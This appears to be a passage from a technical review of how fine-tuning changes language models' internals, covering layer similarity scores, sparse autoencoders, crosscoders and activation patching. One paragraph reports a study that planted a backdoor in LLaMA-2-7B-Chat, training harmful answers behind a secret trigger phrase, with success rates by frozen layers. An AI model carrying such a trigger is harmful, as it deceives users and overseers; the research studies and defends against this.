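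Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their own models and measured how far each layer's attention weights moved. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Layers with larger weight changes had lower cosine similarity to the base model (a correlation of −0.79). Zhao and colleagues gave the same explanation as Merchant and colleagues, that the training signal weakens as it passes from the last layers back to the early ones, but did not test it.

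Other studies find different curves. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that CKA fell smoothly with depth after reinforcement learning, and suggests that drift from earlier layers passes through all the later ones, which is the carried drift of Wu's decomposition. Drift also depends on the task. In *SliceFine* (2025), models trained to detect paraphrases stayed close to the original, while models trained to judge sentiment or grammaticality drifted more in the upper layers as the rank of the update grew from 1 to 7.

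*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) provides a clear exception to the rule about top layers. In a Llama 3.2 Vision model fine-tuned to estimate water depth from photographs, CKA was lowest at layer 17 of 40, at 0.395, and layers 13 to 22 or so changed most. Linear probes detected the information about water depth higher up, in layers 23 to 38.

### Separating the model from the optimizer

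If lower layers simply receive smaller updates, the depth profile reflects the training procedure more than the model. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 240 training runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, but the set also included Mamba and RWKV, which process text without a transformer's attention. All runs used Wikipedia sentences, and the objectives included next-token prediction and contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart.

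Billa recorded hidden states at seven depths for 290 fixed inputs, and mainly used Procrustes distance to compare them. This is the gap that remains between the hidden states from before and after training once both sets are centred and scaled to the same overall size, and one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 to √2 (about 1.41) and ignores the same kinds of change as CKA. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. Its slope is positive if drift grows towards the output.

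The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. This count somewhat overstates the finding, because a fifth of those runs froze the lower half of the network, which almost guarantees a positive slope, and another fifth gave lower layers smaller learning rates. But the slope was also positive with a single learning rate for all layers, and with rank-8 LoRA adapters in every layer, the set-up closest to a private adapter. When Pythia-160m was trained on next-token prediction with LoRA, the distance was about 0.03 in the middle of the network and 0.20 at the end. LoRA runs on models with 6.7 and 6.9 billion weights also gave positive slopes.

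The share of change in the final layer depended mainly on the model. The last of the seven depths accounted for 41% of the total CKA change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, and at least 98% in GPT-2 medium and OPT-125m. The figures for GPT-2 medium and OPT-125m are suspiciously high. A few very large coordinates could keep CKA near 1 in the middle layers, hiding the drift until the model rescales the state before its output head. Billa did not check for this.

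Billa introduced an "equal-step" control to remove the difference in update size between layers. After each training step, it rescales every layer's weight change to exactly 0.1% of the length of that layer's weights. If a step changes a lower layer by 0.02% and the top layer by 0.2%, the control multiplies the first change by five and halves the second, keeping the direction of both. If unequal updates alone caused the depth profile, the slope should disappear.

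The table gives the slopes for next-token prediction, or for masked-word prediction in the case of BERT.

| Model | Block design | Ordinary slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
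| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In a sequential block, the feed-forward network works on the output of the attention step, while in a parallel block both take the same input and the layer adds their outputs. Among the small models, the slope remained in all three sequential ones, but it shrank in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia, which use parallel blocks. This pattern did not hold in the larger models Billa ran, where Pythia had the steeper slope and the sequential OPT had lost more than half of its own. Billa ran only one model of each design at that size, so it's hard to say what drives the difference. Llama-2-7B, the model most often used for private adapters, has sequential blocks, but the control was not run on models with more than 1.4 billion weights.

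The control also has side effects. For SimCSE, a contrastive objective, the slope vanished or turned negative in all four small generative models. Billa attributes this to the rescaling, which amplified mostly noise in lower layers that had received almost no gradient. The rescaling also increased total drift, although Billa had chosen the step size to keep it comparable. In Pythia-160m on next-token prediction, the distance at 40% of the depth rose from 0.09 to 0.96. The two columns of slopes therefore reflect differences in how much the model changed as well as where.

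A single slope can miss a rise and fall across layers. The fitted slope for Pythia-160m was zero, although the distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 and then fell to 0.48 at the output. Ordinary SimCSE training produced a similar rise and fall in the same model (0.13, 1.18 and 0.57), but the fitted slope was positive.

Where drift still increases toward the top layers under the control, unequal update sizes can't be the whole cause. But the top layers may not be inherently more changeable, because drift carries over from layer to layer. Even if every layer added the same amount, the total could be largest at the top. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring, under the control, the drift each layer adds separately from the drift carried over from earlier layers.

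### Predicting the affected layers before training

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, claim that a developer can identify the layers that fine-tuning will affect most without seeing the fine-tuning data. They take the model before fine-tuning and compute the CKA between each layer and its neighbours. A low value means that the representation changes quickly from one layer to the next. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the representation changed quickly between layers 8 and 14 for texts from all five datasets they used.

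They then fine-tuned the model, restored a small group of neighbouring layers to their earlier weights, and measured the test loss. The loss tended to be highest when the restored layers had low CKA. Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's CKA and this loss ran from −0.51 to −0.97, where −1 would mean that lower CKA always went with higher loss. For LLaMA-2-7B without chat training, it ran from −0.31 to 0.15, so CKA barely predicted the loss. Developers often start per-user training from a chat model, so this failure may matter little in practice, but it shows that the pattern doesn't follow from the architecture alone.

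Liu and colleagues measured how much the new task depends on a layer's new weights, not how far its hidden states drifted. Their results are therefore compatible with the studies that found the largest change in the top layers. A small change in a middle layer can greatly affect the loss because all later layers build on its output.

The prediction proved useful in two further tests on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Test loss fell further in the early steps when Liu and colleagues trained only the five layers with the lowest CKA than when they trained only the five with the highest. They also fine-tuned the model on data that taught it to give harmful answers after a secret trigger phrase. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases when they trained all layers, in 17.7% when they froze the five high-CKA layers, and in 9% when they froze the five low-CKA layers.

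### Similar drift with different results

In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) tested whether a low similarity score means that training has damaged the model. The test used E5-base-v2, an embedding model originally trained with contrastive learning. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and a search system ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's.

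Tonmoy trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and answers. Some runs kept the contrastive objective, and others trained the model to predict masked words in the same passages. All runs used the same number of passes, learning rate and adapter settings, and each condition had three seeds. Tonmoy measured the drift of the final vectors with CKA and with neighbourhood preservation, the average share of a text's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest after training.

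The last two columns of the table give the change in retrieval quality, in points out of 100, on MS MARCO and on NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark.

| Change to E5 | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights trained | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise on the weights | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
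| Masked-word LoRA, Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked-word LoRA, MS MARCO | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Contrastive training left retrieval scores within the base model's margin of error, but masked-word training lowered them by 10 points or more. Tonmoy had registered in advance that a drop of at least 5 points from masked-word training on the MS MARCO passages would mean the training objective had caused the earlier damage, while almost no drop would mean the unfamiliar Wikipedia text had caused it. The result therefore pointed to the objective.

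Tonmoy describes the drift in these conditions as matched, at a CKA of about 0.83, but the match is loose. Contrastive LoRA has a CKA of 0.884 and masked-word LoRA 0.807, so the second is about two thirds further from a perfect score. Tonmoy calls this mismatch conservative, but it favours the similarity scores, since the models that drifted more also lost more. The scores don't change in proportion to the damage, though. Across the contrastive, noise and masked-word conditions, the loss of neighbours varied by a factor of 1.4, while the damage on MS MARCO varied by a factor of nearly 8. Retrieval may hold up until drift passes some threshold and then collapse, and these runs can't rule that out.

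The noise condition is a cleaner comparison. Noise and contrastive LoRA have almost the same CKA, 0.880 and 0.884, but on NFCorpus the model with noise lost 6.6 points and the contrastive LoRA model lost 1.4. Contrastive training of all the weights kept the same share of neighbours as noise and had a lower CKA, but lost only 1.6 points. On MS MARCO the order is reversed, and noise does the least harm. Models with nearly the same CKA or share of neighbours can therefore lose different amounts of performance, and which model is worse depends on the benchmark.

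In another control, Tonmoy replaced the trained adapter with a random one of the same rank and the same size in each layer. CKA stayed at 0.9998 and retrieval did not get worse. The size of a weight change therefore doesn't determine the drift. Training had changed the weights in directions to which the model was far more sensitive than to random ones.

With BERT as the starting point, the model that drifted more did better. Masked-word training kept 84% of neighbours and improved retrieval on NFCorpus by 1.2 points, while contrastive training kept 32% and improved it by 16 points. BERT had originally learned from masked words, so further masked-word training changed little and left it bad at retrieval, whereas contrastive training taught it something it needed for search.

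These results refute the general claim that performance can be inferred from a similarity score, since refuting it takes only one counterexample. Tonmoy still recommends the scores for detecting change and says they track the size of the effect when the objective stays the same.

All the models in the study are encoders, which don't generate text. CKA ignores any rotation applied to all the vectors together. Such a rotation leaves search rankings unchanged but can severely distort a generative model's logits, so retrieval is a favourable case for CKA. The warning therefore applies at least as strongly to generative models, although this follows from the algebra and the study didn't test it. The 10-point loss doesn't carry over. Per-user training usually keeps the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, and in that respect it resembles masked-word training on BERT, where drift was small.

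### What a layer score can locate

Whole-layer comparison locates change reliably when the inputs and the measure are fixed. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA on 150 prompts was lowest at the third-to-last layer. The layer-by-layer CKA curve was nearly identical (r = 0.99) for paraphrased prompts and for three training runs with different seeds. The paper calls the result correlational and treats the layer only as a candidate cause of the new behaviour.

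Measured drift can depend on the kind of input. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model with its base on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In layers 20 to 26, the gap between CKA and 1 was 1.45 to 2.27 times as large on the harmful prompts as on the harmless ones, but in layers 12 to 16 the harmless prompts showed slightly more drift. Tonmoy found a similar effect in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text, where one adapter disturbed 67% of neighbourhoods on inputs like its training data and 29% on general images. Testing a user's adapter only on general text could therefore miss much of the drift on text the user writes.

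Probe results also depend on how the probe is set up. Tonmoy got 63.5% accuracy on E5 vectors from a probe trained on 2,000 examples, and 92% on the same vectors from one trained on 10,000 with better-chosen settings. The weaker probe's accuracy rose by about 14 points during fine-tuning, while the stronger probe's stayed flat. Someone using only the weaker probe would have reported that fine-tuning had added information to the vectors.

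The layers that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that contribute most to the right answer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four generative models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, translation and question answering. To find which parts of each model mattered, they compared its activations on a normal input with those on an input that lacked the key information, such as a review with its emotional words masked. They then used gradients to estimate how much each internal connection contributed to the right answer.

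The important connections clustered in certain layers, which were largely unrelated to the layers that had changed most. This can happen because Li and colleagues measured importance in the finished model, where a part built during pretraining can be essential to a task even if fine-tuning did not change it.

High drift also does not mark the best place for an adapter. On school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues got 37.5% accuracy from OLMo2-7B with LoRA in only the second of five equal segments from the input, compared with 28% with LoRA in all layers. In OLMo2-1B, LoRA in the top segment alone gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Billa put adapters in the layers that had drifted most and found mixed results in BERT and a small advantage over random layers in Mamba. In most of those comparisons, spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers worked best.

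## Comparing individual features before and after training

Whole-layer scores can show where a model changed, but not whether it gained a new concept or started using an old one more often. Feature dictionaries can help separate these cases, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model should still describe the tuned model well if training only changed how strongly existing features activate.

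### Reusing the base model's dictionary

A 2024 forum post by Kissane and colleagues reports the result in its title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*. A chat model is a base model trained further to hold conversations. *Feature Drift* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the hidden states of both models about equally well, even though individual features activated differently in the chat model. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the model already had.

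An SAE trained on the base model can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's hidden states well and still miss much of what training changed. Suppose its reconstruction of a hidden state of length 100 is off by 30, and training then adds a drift of 10 that the SAE doesn't capture at all. If the drift is at right angles to the original error, the total error rises only to √(30² + 10²), or about 31.6, so the SAE would seem to transfer almost perfectly. To study small changes, such as those from fine-tuning for one user, researchers have to look at the features themselves or at the drift alone.

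### Small angles in hidden states, large angles in features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, took the first of these routes. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google that could already follow instructions, and trained all its weights on each of four tasks separately: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used only 50 examples, while the others used 2,000 each.

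Chopra then ran held-out texts from the same task through the model before and after training, and passed both sets of hidden states through SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarity at the end of training for one early and one late layer of the model's 26, using the largest dictionary (262,144 features).

| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
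|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

These values come from the paper's tables. Its introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, without explaining the difference.

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the hidden states largely undisturbed while the SAE features diverge. The claim about hidden states is too strong, because their cosine similarity of 0.960 corresponds to a relative drift of 28% if vector lengths stay the same. By the same conversion, the SAE features' cosine of 0.557 is a drift of 94%. That is a little over three times as far, which is still a large gap.

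Some of the gap may come from how these SAEs work. They set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and pass on the full value above it. Suppose ten features have a threshold of 1 and all start at 1.01. If five of them slip to 0.99, the SAE switches those five off, and the cosine between the old and new features is 0.71. The inputs to the threshold still have a cosine above 0.999. (The threshold can also hide changes, since a feature that rises from 0 to 0.95 never registers.)

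The size of the dictionary probably adds to this. Each hidden state has only 1,152 numbers, so many of the 262,144 features must point in similar directions. If a hidden state shifts slightly and a near-duplicate replaces the original feature, the cosine between the two sets of features treats the two features as unrelated. Chopra found the same divergence with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, but those are also much larger than the hidden state.

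The hidden-state cosine has the opposite weakness, because it can hide real changes. Hidden states at different positions often share a large common component, which Chopra did not subtract. If this component is five times as long as the token-specific part and perpendicular to it, the token-specific part can turn by 90 degrees while the overall cosine is still 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant offset before computing its features, so it may pick up changes that the raw cosine hides.

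A simple control would help to tell whether the SAE exaggerates the change. It would add a random vector of the same length as the measured drift to each original hidden state, then recompute the SAE cosine. If the cosine also falls to about 0.56, the drop mainly reflects the SAE's sensitivity. If it stays near 0.9, training moved the hidden states in directions that affect the features. Chopra doesn't report such a test.

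The table suggests that the size of the drift doesn't fully determine how much the features change. At layer 22, tool calling and refusal training moved the hidden states by similar amounts (0.976 and 0.980), but the SAE cosines are 0.873 and 0.707. However, Chopra measured each task on its own texts, with only 13 for tool calling, so the difference may come from the texts and not from what the model learned.

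Chopra also tried to identify which features had changed by extracting the main directions of the drift and nudging the original hidden states along each one. A feature counted as flipped if the nudge switched it on or off. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the drift's variance, depending on the task, compared with 17–33% at layer 22. Drift at layer 7 was therefore close to one-dimensional, although a few tokens with very large drift could produce the same figures. The nudges only allow comparisons among drift directions, so they don't replace the missing random control.

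A language model then sorted the most affected features into seven groups, using automatic descriptions of what each one responds to. Four of the ten flipped features at layer 22 after MultiNLI training were programming features, although MultiNLI involves no programming. Chopra takes this as a sign of collateral damage, but the sample is small, and the paper doesn't report how common programming features are in the whole dictionary.

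More seriously, the claim that safety training mainly affects the early layers rests on 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Refusal training had three drift directions that stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22, and the method keeps ten features for each, so the counts only reflect the number of directions. The same exact ratio holds for all four tasks. Chopra's own cosines, by contrast, show more change at layer 22 than at layer 7 for every task, including refusal training.

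### Training a dictionary on the drift alone

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained new SAEs on the drift itself. The base model was Gemma-2-9B, with LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on its attention matrices. All four adapters were trained on the same 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Prasanth K ran the same texts through the model with and without each adapter, took the difference between the two sets of hidden states, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the differences for each adapter at each of six layers, making 24 SAEs in total.

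The paper equates these differences with BAx, the adapter's own contribution. That is true for a single matrix, but the hidden state after a whole layer also contains drift from earlier layers. The new features therefore describe the adapter's total effect up to that layer.

For each new feature, Prasanth K looked for the closest match among the 16,384 features Google had trained on the base model. The closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.071, and over 99% of the new features had no match above 0.3. Prasanth K compares this average with the value of about 0 expected for random directions and concludes that the alignment is weak but real.

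The right baseline for the medians is the best match expected by chance, not zero, which is the average for one random pair. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine of a random pair has a typical size of 1/√3584, or 0.017. Each new feature's best match was chosen from 16,384 candidates, and the best of that many random draws is usually about four times the typical size. Two dictionaries of purely random directions would therefore give a median best match of about 0.066, close to the paper's medians of 0.0655 to 0.0671.

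A second comparison has the same problem. Prasanth K measured the angles between the 256 main directions of one dictionary and those of the other. The average was about 74 degrees, which the paper calls rigorous evidence of separation, but two random sets of 256 directions in a space of this size would average about 77 degrees. On both measures, the new features match the base model's barely better than chance.

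LoRA may really write in directions the base dictionary doesn't contain, or many of the new features may never have activated during training and so kept their random starting directions. Prasanth K doesn't report how many features never activated.

A third possibility is that the adapter adjusts many existing features at once. If it raises 100 base features by the same amount, and their directions are at right angles to each other, the resulting drift has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them. The drift would look new when compared with any single feature, even though it consists entirely of old ones. A low best match can therefore mean either new features or a broad adjustment of old ones.

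Two SAEs trained on the same model would not match perfectly either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree on most of their features. The paper itself tested transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. In the largest, only 22,000 of about a million features (about 2%) had a close counterpart in a second run with a different seed. Prasanth K found strong matches for an even smaller share, at most 0.02%, but acknowledges that the study has no baseline of this kind and calls adding one a priority for future work.

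The gap in reconstruction error looks more impressive, but the test puts Google's SAEs at a disadvantage. On unseen text, the new SAEs had errors of 34% to 65% of the drift's length. Google's SAEs had errors of 113% to 246%, worse than the 100% they would get by returning zero. They were trained to reconstruct complete hidden states, and their thresholds and constant offset are suited to those, not to the difference between two hidden states. A fairer test would run the two hidden states through Google's SAE separately, subtract the reconstructions, and compare the result with the actual drift. Without that test, Prasanth K's warning that safety audits based on existing SAEs may miss what an adapter does is plausible but not established.

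Prasanth K also mentions, as the main limitation, that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. Their internal representations had drifted, and at layer 38 their CKA with the base model was about 0.94. Their next-token probabilities had also changed considerably on the training text, where the loss fell from about 2.0 to 1.0. The paper gives no KL divergences or logit margins for the test prompts, so it's hard to know whether the identical outputs show internal drift without a change in output behavior.

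### Feature change against output change

*The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, a newsletter post by Blackwell about joint work with John Holman, reports measurements of features and outputs on the same set of models. It refers to a forthcoming paper that does not seem to have appeared yet. Blackwell trained 12 LoRA adapters, one for each combination of four corpora and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. Each adapter had rank 16, acted only on the attention matrices, and was trained for 50 steps.

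The corpora were Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, Seneca's *Letters*, advertising copy, and Alpaca. The first two are each mainly one person's writing, so they most resemble a user's history.

The measure of output drift was the KL divergence between the base and tuned models' next-token predictions. In a talk about the same runs, *Fine Tuning Lora*, Blackwell describes the measure of internal drift as a ratio of two reconstruction errors. The first is the error when a dictionary fitted to one model reconstructs the activations of the other, and the second is the dictionary's error on the model it was fitted to. A ratio of 1 would mean the dictionaries are interchangeable. Blackwell reports the peak ratio for each run. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

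| Training text | Internal change (peak ratio) | Output change (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca instructions | 39.8 | 1.41 |

Fine-tuning on advertising copy changed the model's internal representations most and its outputs least, while fine-tuning on Alpaca did the reverse. The rank correlation between internal and output change is −0.80, and Blackwell concludes that the two "actively anti-correlate" in large models.

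Four points are too few to support a negative relation between the two measures. Four of the 24 possible orderings of four items give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so if the measures were unrelated, a result this negative would occur one time in six, and one this strong in either direction one time in three. Each point is also a single training run. Over all 12 runs the correlation is +0.71, which Blackwell attributes to larger models scoring higher on both measures. That explanation is reasonable, but the 70-billion-parameter runs are then the only evidence for the negative relation, because the corpora hardly differ in the smaller models.

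One reliable pair is enough to establish the weaker claim, that larger internal change does not always come with larger output change. The best candidate is advertising copy and Alpaca, where the internal measures differ by a factor of 8.5 and the KL divergences differ by a factor of 3 in the opposite direction. The pair's reliability depends on the two measures.

The peak ratio could be very sensitive to its denominator, the dictionary's error on its own model. If that error is 0.01 and the error on the other model is 0.1, the ratio is 10. If the error on its own model falls to 0.0003 and the other stays at 0.1, the ratio is over 300. Advertising copy is repetitive, so a dictionary might fit it unusually well.

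In *The Pattern Holds*, an earlier test on the 3-billion-parameter model, Blackwell trained an SAE with 12,000 features on only 2,400 vectors of advertising copy. With five features for every example, an SAE can come close to memorising its training data. But the ratio stayed high on texts the adapter had never seen, with a median of 7.7 at layer 22, so memorisation doesn't fully explain the effect. Blackwell doesn't report the separate errors or the dictionary sizes for the 70-billion-parameter runs, which makes the figure of 340 hard to interpret.

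The output change for advertising copy is also larger than Blackwell's description suggests. According to the post, a standard evaluation of outputs would classify that model as barely changed. But according to the talk, its most likely token matched the base model's 79% of the time, so about one token in five was different. Advertising copy still changed the outputs least of the four, and the agreement for Alpaca was 41%.

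The disagreement between internal and output drift depends on the internal measure. Blackwell repeated the comparison with CKA, which agreed moderately with the dictionary ratio in the middle layers (a correlation of 0.62) but not in the late ones. By CKA, Alpaca changed the most of the four in the last 30% of the layers, and its output also changed the most. Blackwell counts this as confirmation that different mechanisms are at work. For Alpaca at least, an internal measure near the output head would have correctly indicated the large change in output, as expected, since drift in those layers soon reaches the logits.

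### New features or reweighted ones

Blackwell explains the results with two mechanisms. When a model lacks the features to represent some kind of text, training has to build them, which produces a large internal change. These new features affect the output only if the model uses them when generating text. When the model already has the right features, training only reweights them, which takes little internal change but can alter the output a lot. A model with 70 billion weights has already been trained on many instructions and answers, so fine-tuning on Alpaca only has to make an existing skill the default.

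This would explain why a small adapter can transform a model's style. It is hard to say in advance which features a model lacks. An obvious indicator is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4.4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.4 equally likely tokens. One would expect fine-tuning to build new features where perplexity is high.

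Blackwell found the opposite. The Marcus Aurelius corpus had the lowest perplexity of the four for the largest base model, at 4.4, but the steepest rise in new features between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Advertising copy had the highest perplexity, at 14.5, but no comparable rise. Blackwell concludes that a model can predict a text well and still lack specialised features for it. That may be true, but if new features are the only evidence that a model lacked something, this explanation can't be used to predict which texts will require new features.

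An ablation provides some independent support. Blackwell took the Alpaca adapter on the largest model and clamped the features a crosscoder had selected towards their values in the base model. This partly reversed the change in output, while clamping the same number of random features or adding noise of the same size did not. The selected features therefore seem to account for part of the adapter's effect, although Blackwell doesn't report how large a part. Blackwell reports no such test for advertising copy, so the more surprising claim, that large new structures there have little influence on the output, remains untested.

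An earlier study of the 3-billion-parameter model is hard to reconcile with this account. In *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*, a talk on the Marcus Aurelius adapter, Blackwell attributes most of the change to reweighting, whereas the later post presents Marcus Aurelius as a case of construction. A crosscoder found 15 features at layer 22 that activated almost exclusively in the tuned model. Some had an obvious meaning, such as one that responded to the halves of contractions like "shouldn" and "isn", which fits a text that avoids contractions. But removing this feature hardly affected the model's predictions, and the same was true of 12 others.

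Among passages of modern commentary on Marcus Aurelius, 78% activated none of the 15 new features, but their reconstruction errors were nearly five times higher with the swapped dictionary, so something other than those features must have changed. Most of the features that the two models shared had become weaker. Weakening was most common among features that responded mainly to modern English (82%, compared with 70% of those that responded mainly to archaic English). This suggests that the adapter produced its archaic style largely by weakening existing features.

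Blackwell also estimates that reweighting accounts for 65% of the variation in reconstruction error between passages. This estimate is less convincing because it is all the variation that the new features didn't account for, which would include noise.

The larger model may develop features that the smaller one does not, or the two analyses may define a new feature differently. The definition also matters in Blackwell's other comparison. At layer 22 of the 3-billion-parameter model, 81 of 664 active features (12.2%) were specific to an adapter trained on twelve styles of advertising copy. For the Marcus Aurelius adapter, the figure was 15 of 286 (5.2%). Blackwell infers that learning twelve styles requires more new features than learning one author's. But the Marcus Aurelius figure came from a crosscoder, while the advertising figure seems to come from running both models' activations through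 an SAE, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

Crosscoders can also label features as new when they are not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the penalty that keeps features sparse, which increases with the length of a feature's direction. If a feature contributes only a little to reconstructing the base model's activations, training the crosscoder may shrink its base direction to zero, even though both models have the feature.

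In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version with a LoRA adapter trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The features specific to the adapted model reappeared with other random seeds, which would normally be a reason to trust them. But removing them affected the task no more specifically than a random control of equal size.

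To see where such features come from, Fujisawa and Kondo gave crosscoders the base model on both sides. When the activations on both sides were identical, none of 12 crosscoders found a feature specific to one side. When they came from different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the comparison with the adapted model. A comparison of two users' models would therefore have to run the same texts through both.

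Per-user training may be a particularly hard case for this method. *DELTA-CROSSCODER* reports that existing crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning is narrow and changes behaviour only in a small area. To address this, it uses a training loss that prioritises directions that differ between the two models. The tests used models with 1 to 7 billion weights that had learned things like false facts or a word game, which are narrow in a different way from one person's style.

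## Testing which internal changes cause the change in output

Comparing two models shows what training changed, but not which of the changes affect the output. To find out, researchers alter a model's computation while it runs and see how the output changes. They can copy activations from one model into the other, switch a feature off or force it on, or scale up everything that training added.

### Copying activations between models

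In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, save the output of some component, and substitute it for the same component's output in another run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. To study fine-tuning, they can run the base model and the tuned model on the same input and patch from one into the other. Patching from the tuned model into the base model tests whether a change in one component is enough to produce the new behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that change.

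The effects of individual patches don't generally add up to the total change in output. In the earlier two-layer example, the base model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and the tuned model multiplies it by 2.1 and then by 2.9. For an input of 1, the outputs are 6 and 6.09. Patching the tuned model's first-layer output into the base model gives 2.1 × 3 = 6.3. This changes the output by 0.3, over three times the 0.09 change from training.

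Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced patching between models to explain a side effect of fine-tuning. Their prompts described seven objects in lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of these correctly, while two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

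Prakash and colleagues first looked for the attention heads that do this task in Llama-7B. Attention heads are units that work in parallel within a layer, each choosing which earlier tokens to read from. Together, 72 heads could do the task with every other head's output fixed at its average. Some of these heads find the object's position in the list and pass it on, and others use the position to fetch the object's name. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the tuned models.

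| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, because the 72 heads that the original model used reach at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy. But the models had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning. Goat-7B gained 16 points, and these heads account for only 7 of them (6 in FLoat-7B), so more than half of the improvement depends on other heads.

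Searching the models fine-tuned on arithmetic from scratch produced circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original heads. The additional heads did the same jobs. Fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a model, so these must have come from elsewhere in the network. The exact number is less meaningful because the search ranks heads without giving a clear cut-off.

They then patched the name-fetching heads' outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to the tuned models' level. The base model could use these activations directly, so training had not changed their format much. However, the name-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect changes in earlier layers. The improvement passes through these heads, but training may have produced it in those earlier layers. Giving the base model only the heads' tuned weights, so that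 they act on its own hidden states, would show how much of the improvement comes from changes to the heads themselves.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often a given letter, usually a, occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get every answer in that data right by counting a and adding 1.

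After this training, the model seemed to have lost its ability to count a's. But when Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, it could count them again and got worse at the new task. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from its hidden states. Jain and colleagues call the small transformation that training adds on top of an old ability a wrapper. In this case, a small, local internal change had completely altered the output.

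The search selected neurons whose removal most helped the model count a, so the test shows that removing a few is enough, but not that training changed only those. Retraining gave weaker support. The model took about 3,000 steps to relearn to count a perfectly, compared with 4,500 for a control that had started out counting b.

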